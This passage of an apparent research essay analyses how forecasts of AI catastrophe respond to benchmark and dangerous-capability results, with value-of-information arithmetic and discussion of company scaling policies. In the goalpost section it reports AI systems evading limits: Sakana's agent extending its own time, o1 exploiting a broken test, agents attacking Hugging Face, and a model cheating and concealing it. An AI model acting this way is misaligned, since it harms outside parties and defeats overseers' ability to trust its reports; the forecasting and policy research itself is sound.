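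The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has made the same kind of mistake. In April and May 2026 it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

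Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, scored a wider set of predictions in October. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest behind and AI experts somewhat closer. Company leaders were the main group to err toward optimism, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, and several were still far too low:

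| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: around 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

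Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he assumed a rate of progress between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings. His forecasts improved after he corrected these mistakes at the end of 2025.

Although some forecasts were too low, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. This matters for catastrophe forecasts because they depend on what AI does in the world as well as on its test scores.

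LEAP's ninth survey gives a rough estimate of how much faster progress should raise a forecast of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a factor of about 12. For 2050 and 2100, the factor is 5. The experts' median forecasts for 2100 are 5% overall, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If test results persuade someone who holds these views to move 10 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, their forecast rises by a tenth of the gap between 2% and 10%, from 5% to 5.8%. The results would have to change their view of the next few years far more than this to double their forecast for the century.

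### When the same people answered twice

The 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 and the 5% that LEAP experts gave in 2026 came from different panels, so the gap doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind in response to the test results.

LEAP has repeated one broad question with the same panel. In summer 2025 it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It asked again nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average expected levels:

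| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are real but small changes of mind. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. In the 2023 study, weeks of argument barely changed the skeptics' forecasts. Nine months of news seems to have had more effect, although the two studies covered different questions.

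The scale counts benefits such as a cure for cancer as well as catastrophes, so expecting a large impact doesn't mean expecting danger. 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive. LEAP's 2026 survey results don't include catastrophe forecasts from the same people at two dates, so there is no direct measurement of how test results since 2023 have changed those forecasts.

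Some people who already expected AI to advance quickly now expect powerful AI even sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines within three months of publishing its model. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the finding moved many people toward shorter timelines. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But someone who was already very worried may shorten their timelines without much changing their probability of catastrophe.

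Suppose a skeptic held the 2023 group's median views and now sees a 25% chance that an evaluator will report a yes. If their views haven't otherwise changed, the earlier calculation implies that they should already have tripled their forecast of catastrophe, before any such report. Nobody has published what the 11 skeptics believe now.

### The test result that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold

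Forecasters sometimes say that a test result would substantially change their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments by early 2026.

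Most of the study's participants thought AI would not match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, before the study came out. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies a likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with roughly 1.5 and 2.5 for the median changes on the replication question. The ratio is higher partly because the epidemic would happen two years after the test result, while a catastrophe by 2100 could come seven decades after evaluators report replication. The path from the ability to the harm is also shorter. Some people already want to cause mass deaths, and many experts think a lack of skill stops them. The test was meant to show that AI could supply that skill. A model that can replicate would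 still need a reason to use the ability against people, and further abilities to do much harm with it.

The good and bad news were also easier to separate. Someone who imagines evaluators reporting dangerous replication also imagines competent evaluators and an alarmed public, both of which lower the risk. A high score on a virology test is little evidence about anyone's defenses, and the researchers asked about defenses in separate questions. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. If AI companies also made their models hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, a reduction of about nine tenths of the added risk.

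The fivefold rise in the experts' forecast was an increase of only 1.2 percentage points, while Yael expected a positive replication report to add 7.6 points.

Experts do not seem to have adopted the higher figure after o3 passed the test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. If anything, the answer should have been slightly higher than in the first study, because this time $1 trillion in damage also counted. The two panels aren't the same people, and the second may have assumed that safeguards would work, which would make its 0.3% close to the first panel's 0.4%. Some of the second panel may also not have known about the test result. Still, a reader who took the 1.5%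 as a prediction of what experts would soon believe would have been badly wrong.

The second survey also compared the same people's forecasts with the results of a much better test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory work like that involved in building a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. So the groups that kept underestimating AI's benchmark scores had overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory.

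After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 participants who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about two thirds. Forecasts also moved closer together, but the result may explain only part of this because participants had also seen one another's answers.

Their conditional forecasts were more modest than those of the first panel. If a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if it again found no benefit. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Only a very strong laboratory result would bring these forecasters close to the first panel's figure for a written test. That seems reasonable, because the trial measures something much closer to the harm.

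### What AI forecasters say

AI models can answer the same questions every week, so they should eventually give a better record of how forecasts respond to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) does this with four models. At its launch in September 2026, they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

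The AI models' conditional forecasts mentioned earlier come from AIRO. They depend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The models' median forecast was that the best AI system would score 176 on the index on March 10, 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high under the assumption of a 75th-percentile score, which would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

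A 42% increase from one index score is a fairly strong reaction, and the averaging rule requires lower forecasts after other scores to balance it. Suppose a single forecaster reacts this strongly and their risk estimate keeps rising with the score. The top quarter of outcomes would then raise the forecast by at least 42% on average, so the other three quarters must lower it by at least 14% on average. If AIRO's forecasts go up after high scores but never come down after ordinary ones, the models are making the same error as Participant 21.

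The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Their median of 6% is three times the LEAP experts' 2%, but this is again a difference between panels and doesn't show that anyone changed their forecast. AIRO's makeup will also change as new models replace old ones. The median could jump because a new model gives a different forecast, so anyone measuring reactions to a test result should compare the same model's answers before and after it.

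### Whether forecasters moved the goalposts

In his 2024 essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Scott Alexander complained that people downgrade AI milestones as soon as a machine passes them. One of his examples was an automated scientist from the company Sakana, which edited its own code to give itself more time. Another was OpenAI's o1, code-named Strawberry, which got around a broken hacking test by exploiting a mistake in how the testers had set up the system. A few years earlier, either might have sounded like the start of a disaster, but both turned out to have dull explanations.

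These results had mundane explanations. Sakana's program did nothing outside its own experiment, and o1 used an opening that the testers had left by accident. The models that copied themselves at Fudan had every obstacle removed, and much of the shutdown resistance in 2025 came from unclear instructions. People who had imagined a cunning AI escaping from a secure laboratory were right to be less impressed. Early instances of a milestone are usually weak evidence because they occur under the easiest conditions that count.

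A reason for dismissing one test result justifies dismissing the next only if it applies there too. In 2024, it was reasonable to discount the o1 result because the test was misconfigured. In 2026, after days of coordinated work, 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their test. Broken tasks explain why the agents started looking for a way to cheat, but they don't make the attack small or harmless. Anyone who discounted the o1 result because o1 had stayed inside the test environment should have changed their forecast more after the Hugging Face attack.

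Reassuring results call for the same discipline. In June 2026 METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often and sometimes concealed it. METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behavior was so open and that OpenAI was willing to report it, and reasoned that worse tendencies would probably show up too. Less than two weeks later, agents running on that model and others were organizing on the message board. OpenAI then built a test of whether models go beyond their assigned scope when a task is hard or impossible. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time.

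If visible misbehavior is reassuring because it shows that detection works, its disappearance can't be reassuring for the same reason. METR took a consistent position before seeing the result, saying that much less misbehavior in future models could make it more concerned because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI may instead have fixed the problem, and a single score of zero isn't enough to tell which happened.

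The replication question is harder to reinterpret in this way, because Rosenberg and colleagues wrote its rules in 2023. No model has met the third part, so nobody has yet broken a promise to update if the answer was yes. The virology test supports Alexander's argument better. The researchers named the test and the score in advance, and the experts said what they would believe if a model reached that score. A model reached it within months, yet the next panel's forecast was no higher. The laboratory trial later gave a good reason to discount the written test, but the second panel had given its 0.3% forecast before it saw the trial's result.

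Forecasters can also respond reasonably to each test result and still underreact to the results as a whole. Suppose ten results each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Any one of them would move a forecast of 5% only to about 5.9%, which many people would round back to 5%. If the results were independent, all ten together would have a ratio of about 6 and move the forecast to 25%. Results from similar models and similar tests overlap a lot, so their combined effect is well below that, though still above zero. A forecaster who has rounded away each result since 2023 will have missed that effect.

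## When a result is worth having for a decision

A new forecast helps people deciding what to do about AI only if it leads them to a different choice, so they can sometimes safely ignore small changes that forecasters should still record. The engineer Ronald Howard argued in 1966 that the value of information to someone making a decision depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities.

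Decision value is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before. It is zero if no result would change the choice. It is measured in whatever someone stands to lose, such as money or lives, while information value is measured in units such as bits.

### A precaution that pays above 5%

Suppose a government could take a precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 20. If the forecast probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the precaution saves 20*p* on average, so it is worth taking if *p* is above 5%. The government's forecast is 4%, so it does nothing, because the expected loss of 0.8 is less than the cost of the precaution.

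Evaluators then offer to run a dangerous-capability test. The test has a 30% chance of a positive result, which would raise the forecast to 7%. A negative result would lower it to 2.7%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 40 end in catastrophe. The result is positive in 300 futures, including 21 of those 40. If the government takes the precaution only after a positive result, it spends 300 and prevents losses of 21 × 20, or 420. The net gain is 120 over 1,000 futures, so the test has a decision value of 0.12.

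More generally, if the precaution costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L*, and *p<sub>r</sub>* is the forecast after result *r*, then

$$\text{Decision value} = \min(c,\,pL) - \sum_r P(r)\min(c,\,p_r L)$$

Each minimum is the cost of the better choice, either paying for the precaution or accepting the risk.

We can compare this, as we did information value, with the most that any test could be worth. Gross's *Value of Information* defines perfect information as the advice of an expert who is always correct. With this advice, the government would take the precaution only in the 40 catastrophic futures, saving 19 each time. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.76, and the test captures 16% of that, compared with only 2.7% of the maximum on the information scale. The share is higher for the decision because the government only needs to know whether the risk is above 5%, and the test is much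 better at settling that than whether the catastrophe will happen.

The next table applies evidence of the same strength to other starting forecasts. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in every row.

| Forecast now | After a positive | After a negative | Share of maximum | Decision value | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 0 | 0.02 |
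| 4% | 7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 6% | 10.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 31% | 14% | 3.8% | 0 | 0.80 |

The test moves the 20% forecast furthest, and that forecaster learns the most from it, but it has no value for this decision because the precaution is justified at both 14% and 31%. At 0.1%, the test has no value because the precaution isn't justified after either result. At 6%, the government would take the precaution without the test, so only a negative result would change its decision, saving it an unnecessary expense. How close a forecast is to a threshold can therefore matter more than how far the result moves it.

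The same reasoning applies to the 2023 forecasters. The answer to the replication question would have left Yael's forecast at either 30.5% or 19.4%. It could therefore change Yael's choice only about precautions that become worth taking at a probability between those two figures, which are those that prevent a loss of 3.3 to 5.2 times their cost. For Blake, whose forecast would have gone to 0.22% or 0.196%, the loss would have to be 455 to 510 times the cost.

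A yes would have moved Kim's forecast from 0.02% to 5%, and a no would have moved it to 0.015%. That range is wide enough to affect decisions about many precautions. If a precaution cost 1 and prevented a loss of 100, the answer would be worth about a fifth as much to Kim as perfect information. Kim saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a yes, but those cases accounted for a quarter of the catastrophe risk in Kim's forecast.

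Real precautions rarely remove the whole risk, which raises the level of risk at which they are worth taking. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss but removes only a twenty-fifth of the risk is worth taking only if the risk is above 25%. So the decision to use even a cheap safeguard can depend on Yael's kind of uncertainty if the safeguard doesn't work very well.

### Free information, and when it isn't free

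None of the decision values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is always true of free information. Someone who maximizes expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at it before deciding. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

Let *V(a, r)* be the probability of result *r* multiplied by the expected utility of act *a* after that result. Then

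$$\sum_r \max_a V(a,r) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_r V(a,r)$$

On the left, the person sees the result and picks the best act for it. On the right, they pick one act to cover every result. Someone who looks first could still choose that one act every time, so looking can't lower the total. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result, as with the 20% forecast. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxes. If each US state has the tax system that raises its own residents' income most, total income must be at least as high as under any single national system.

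Good's proof has conditions, and tests of AI systems can violate most of them. The proof requires that getting the information takes no money or time and doesn't mean missing other opportunities. It also requires that looking at the information doesn't affect anything the outcome of the choice depends on. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of reading a summary of a crime novel before deciding whether to read the novel. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation violated this condition more seriously, because the agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face.

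The proof also assumes that people know which result they have received. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and an observer who can only tell where the hand is to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the observer can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54, and concludes that an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. If the hand points to an even number, the observer favors odd, so anyone who bets after looking will bet on the wrong side every time. Philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of what the observer learns. But a government that regularly misreads ambiguous test results could have the same problem, and would then do better to ignore them.

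A test result is worth having for a decision only if whoever sees it is free to make the choice they think is best. Companies that have promised to act on test results have given up some of that freedom.

### Rules that act on a capability

AI companies usually decide on safeguards using if-then commitments, rather than by comparing a forecast of catastrophe with a threshold. These commitments specify the safeguards a company must have if its models gain a certain ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, uses help with weapons of mass destruction as its example of a "tripwire capability". The aim is to avoid requiring expensive safeguards for models that don't pose the danger.

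METR helped develop if-then commitments and advises companies on them. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), argues that they let people avoid the dispute over how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is far away has no reason to object to a rule they expect never to take effect. Painter also thinks the commitments are useful before any test comes back positive, because executives hire more security and safety staff once they see that a lack of safeguards could delay their next model.

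A tripwire therefore makes a test result useful for decisions, even to people whose forecasts it would barely change. But choosing the tripwire still requires a view of the risk, because the safeguards it triggers should be worth adopting if models have the ability and not if they don't. Skeptics and worried people can both accept a rule in advance and still disagree about whether it meets that standard. Most of the concerned group in the 2023 study would have stayed very worried after a negative finding on replication, and would presumably have wanted strong safeguards without waiting for a positive one.

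Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that the ability, at the levels it had first considered, didn't require those safeguards. It made replication a "checkpoint" instead, which called only for more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. The 2026 policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for replication.

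A positive finding on replication would thus have forced Anthropic to act in 2023, but would not do so by itself today. It is now less useful for the company's decisions, even if it is still just as strong as evidence of catastrophe. Painter has also become more worried about AI that automates AI research than about replication, because once AI research is automated, it will be hard to put an upper bound on what else AI might soon be able to do.

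### Acting before the result is clear

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. The danger was that a model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's rule applied both to models that had reached the threshold for this danger and to models it hadn't yet shown to be far enough below it. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make a model's weights harder to steal.

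This rule reversed the usual roles of positive and negative results. If safeguards are the default, a positive finding changes nothing, and only a convincing all-clear can change the decision. Anthropic had reached an all-clear for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and released it under the weaker standard. Only an all-clear can change the decision of the 6% forecaster in the table, too.

Acting early is sensible when the forecast is just below the threshold. At 4.9%, the average loss from taking the precaution in the example is only 0.02 higher than from doing nothing. Anthropic could also reverse its decision, and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the capability threshold. A reversible precaution protects people while they wait for a later test and preserves most of that test's value.

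Test results that convincingly rule out danger are becoming rare. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Another such test has almost no value for a decision if everyone expects the model to pass and nobody would act differently when it does. In February 2026, Anthropic also said that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, and that doing so was more subjective than it would like. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage.

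### When nobody has to act

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped this. Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards and publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But it turned many of the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

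The main reason Anthropic gives is that one company can't control the total risk. The example shows why this argument could be coherent. Suppose a pause means giving up 1 unit of value. If a pause by every company would prevent a loss of 20, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. If a pause by one company would prevent a loss of only 4, because the others would carry on, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 25%. A company could therefore accept that a test result had raised the risk from 4% to 7% and still not pause.

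The weak point is the 4. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. If others did act, a unilateral pause would prevent more harm than it would by stopping one company alone. But Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, because the old policy had an "escape clause" that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, likewise says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always have revised its policy, though it had been easy to think the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

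Williams and Freund also argue that the old rule gives a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 20, of which the company would bear only 5, and the precaution costs 1. For the company, the precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 20%. If it is free to choose, it will ignore a result that raises the risk to 7%, so the test is worth nothing to it. If a rule forces it to act, each positive result makes it spend 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.35. With a 30% chance of a positive result, the company expects to lose about 0.2 by running a test that is worth 0.12 to society as a whole.

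Free information can therefore harm someone who must act on it against their own interests. Dropping the rule removes the company's reason to avoid bad news, but also makes it much less certain that bad news will change anything. If there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone acts on a positive result, the test in the example is worth 0.03 instead of 0.12. Independent testers and rules that a company can't rewrite would address both problems. Painter wanted more outside review of companies' tests for a similar reason. In February 2025, he thought it quite likely that companies would feel pressure to break their own red lines because a competitor had done so.

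The 2026 policy is still partly binding. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In both cases, a capability finding matters only in combination with evidence about other companies. A version from April 2026 adds that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit.

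Test results can still be useful if they persuade people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and competitors to act, but says this mostly didn't happen, partly because the results were ambiguous. As a remedy, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that companies behave as if they had written their commitments a few years ago, when most people would have agreed to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers. This would stop companies from explaining away each new finding. But it would also bind them to thresholds from when they knew less, including a replication threshold that Anthropic later decided was too low.

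### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Comparing a forecast with a threshold makes sense only if the forecast is reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these forecasts aren't reliable, because there is no class of similar past events to base them on. A government that can't tell a 4% risk from a 6% one doesn't know whether to take the precaution in the example. It also doesn't know what the test is worth, since that depends on how close the forecast is to the 5% threshold.

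The objection that these probabilities are guesses matters more for some precautions than for others. At both groups' medians in the 2023 study, 0.1% and 25%, a precaution is worth taking if it would prevent a loss of more than 1,000 times its cost, and isn't worth taking if the loss is less than 4 times its cost. No one has to settle the forecast in those cases. But many proposals fall between the two, including any pause with a high cost and an uncertain effect, and for those the objection is serious. Refusing to use a probability avoids presenting a guess as a measurement, but the decision still implies a judgment about the risk. Turning down a precaution that would prevent a loss of 20 times its cost, for example, makes sense only if the risk is below 5%.

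In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes keeping probabilities but adding two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because two faces are known not to have one. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

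Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The concerned group's 25% could therefore mean several things:

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
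| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |

The first and last rows are Lohn's. A set of tests might move someone from the last row to the middle one by adding evidence on both sides in the same proportion. Their forecast would still be 25%, so the tests would have no information value by the measure in the 2023 study, even though the person had learned a lot. The tests also wouldn't change a choice that depends only on the probability. But they could make the person less willing to pay for further tests, because there would be less left to find out.

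In the last row, Belief is far below the 5% threshold and Plausibility is far above it, so a government would still need another rule to choose which to act on. The methods for combining experts' answers can also give very different results. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, which is above the threshold. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard method gives 4.2%, which is below it. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

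Lohn's two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe, are still worth asking because they could show whether Yael and Blake disagree about the evidence or about what to assume where there isn't any. A test is likely to reduce only the first kind of disagreement.

### Regulating by conditional forecast

Other researchers want governments to rely on probabilities more. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, argues that tripwires based on demonstrated abilities can come too late, because a model may already have become dangerous in a way nobody was measuring. Abaluck would base the tripwire on a forecast instead:

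1. A government agency, or a body working for it, builds several forecasting systems from different frontier AI models.
2. The systems get read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each one forecasts the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company carries on as planned.
4. If the forecasts go above a set level, the company has to pause.
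5. It can resume once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

The questions would be as exact as those in a betting market. One example is whether, if OpenAI releases GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

This proposal answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The forecasts cover months instead of decades, and the same systems would forecast frequent events, such as release dates and minor security incidents, so regulators could check their accuracy. Because each forecast assumes that the company carries on, it shouldn't stay low merely because the forecaster expects regulators to step in. But a good record on release dates is weak evidence of accuracy on million-death disasters, which are too rare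 to check. In Abaluck's June 2026 comparison, the best AI models were only about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. Alexander later reported that AI had caught up on ordinary questions, which is encouraging, but it was still behind on conditional questions, and these forecasts are conditional.

Abaluck admits that it is hard to set the level of risk that should trigger a pause, and says only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action. Even if such forecasts were perfectly calibrated, nine out of ten alarms raised at exactly 10% would not be followed by extinction. Pausing each time could still be worthwhile given the stakes, but a regulator would have to keep public support through a series of pauses that looked like false alarms.

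The forecasts also wouldn't show which precaution to take. As Abaluck notes, a regulator needs to know how much each response would lower the risk, and those forecasts are harder to make. A company could have a 10% risk that a pause would barely change, or a 1% risk that a simple safeguard would remove. Dangerous-capability tests are useful here because, unlike a single probability, they can identify the ability that a safeguard needs to block.

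### Late results and expensive tests

A result also has to arrive while the precaution can still help. Suppose the test in the first example comes late enough that the precaution can prevent only 15 of the 20 in losses. After a positive result, the government would spend 1 to prevent an expected loss of 1.05, so losing a quarter of the protection cuts the test's decision value by seven eighths, from 0.12 to 0.015. If the delay reduces the preventable loss to 10, the test is worth nothing, because even at 7% the precaution would prevent an expected loss of only 0.7, which is less than it costs.

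Test results are often delayed. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models gave people dangerous biological help, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If evaluators also miss an ability at first, the detection lag that Bova and colleagues modelled adds to the delay.

A less accurate test can be the better choice if its result comes sooner. Suppose a slower, more accurate trial has a 20% chance of raising the same 4% forecast to 10%, and otherwise lowers it to 2.5%. If both results came in time, the trial would be worth 0.2, compared with 0.12 for the quick test. But if waiting for the trial halves the loss that the precaution can prevent, the trial is worth nothing for this decision. It could still help with the next one, such as whether to keep a safeguard adopted because of the quick test.

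Testing more often reduces the delay but can make each test worse. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months and lengthened the interval to six months in 2024, partly to avoid rushed attempts to draw out their abilities. Rushed tests miss more, and a missed ability does the most harm when developers add safeguards only after a positive result. When safeguards are already the default, a missed ability can do harm only if someone removes them because the test found nothing.

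## Which findings would tell us most

Evaluators can't test for everything, and some possible tests would hardly change anyone's forecast. In two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters rated dozens of possible findings on the same scale, so we can see which ones they thought would matter and what those have in common.

### What each group most wanted to know

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions resolving by 2030 by their median information value in each group. These were the top five, with their median shares of maximum:

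| Rank | Skeptical group | Share | Concerned group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 2.43% |
| 2 | Top superforecasters think it over 90% likely that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% |
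| 3 | An AI, acting by itself, changes or heavily influences an election result | 0.03% | The replication question (one-hour version) | 1.35% |
| 4 | Developers try to disable an AI that cost over $10 million after it seeks power | 0.04% | The replication question (ten-minute version) | 1.74% |
| 5 | The US and China both belong to a well-funded intergovernmental body for AI safety | 0.03% | Most people who have studied the alignment problem accept a solution in principle | 1.51% |

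The replication question ranked eighth among the skeptics by information value, but would have ranked second by share, at 0.90%. The skeptics' ranking below first place therefore depends heavily on the measure.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The median skeptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters became more worried, but much less (0.43%) than if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

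Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to treat their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to simply defer to them. Participants would infer that something surprising must have happened if people whose reasoning they trust had moved that far by 2030. Gus, the skeptic, said his reaction to the alignment researchers would "depend on why they are changing their mind".

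If that is right, the question about superforecasters is unsurprisingly more informative than any single piece of evidence, because it covers everything that might persuade them in seven years. But it gives an evaluator little to test, because it doesn't specify what the evidence would be. It also doesn't help the superforecasters themselves, since somebody has to look at the evidence before anyone can follow. An outsider has no obvious reason to trust one side's peers over the other's, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's short-range questions.

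Learning whether the alignment researchers had become less worried would also tend to push the groups further apart. In the median pair, Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if they had and rise to about 34% if they hadn't. The skeptic, Claire, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so their expected disagreement grows by about 10% on the log scale.

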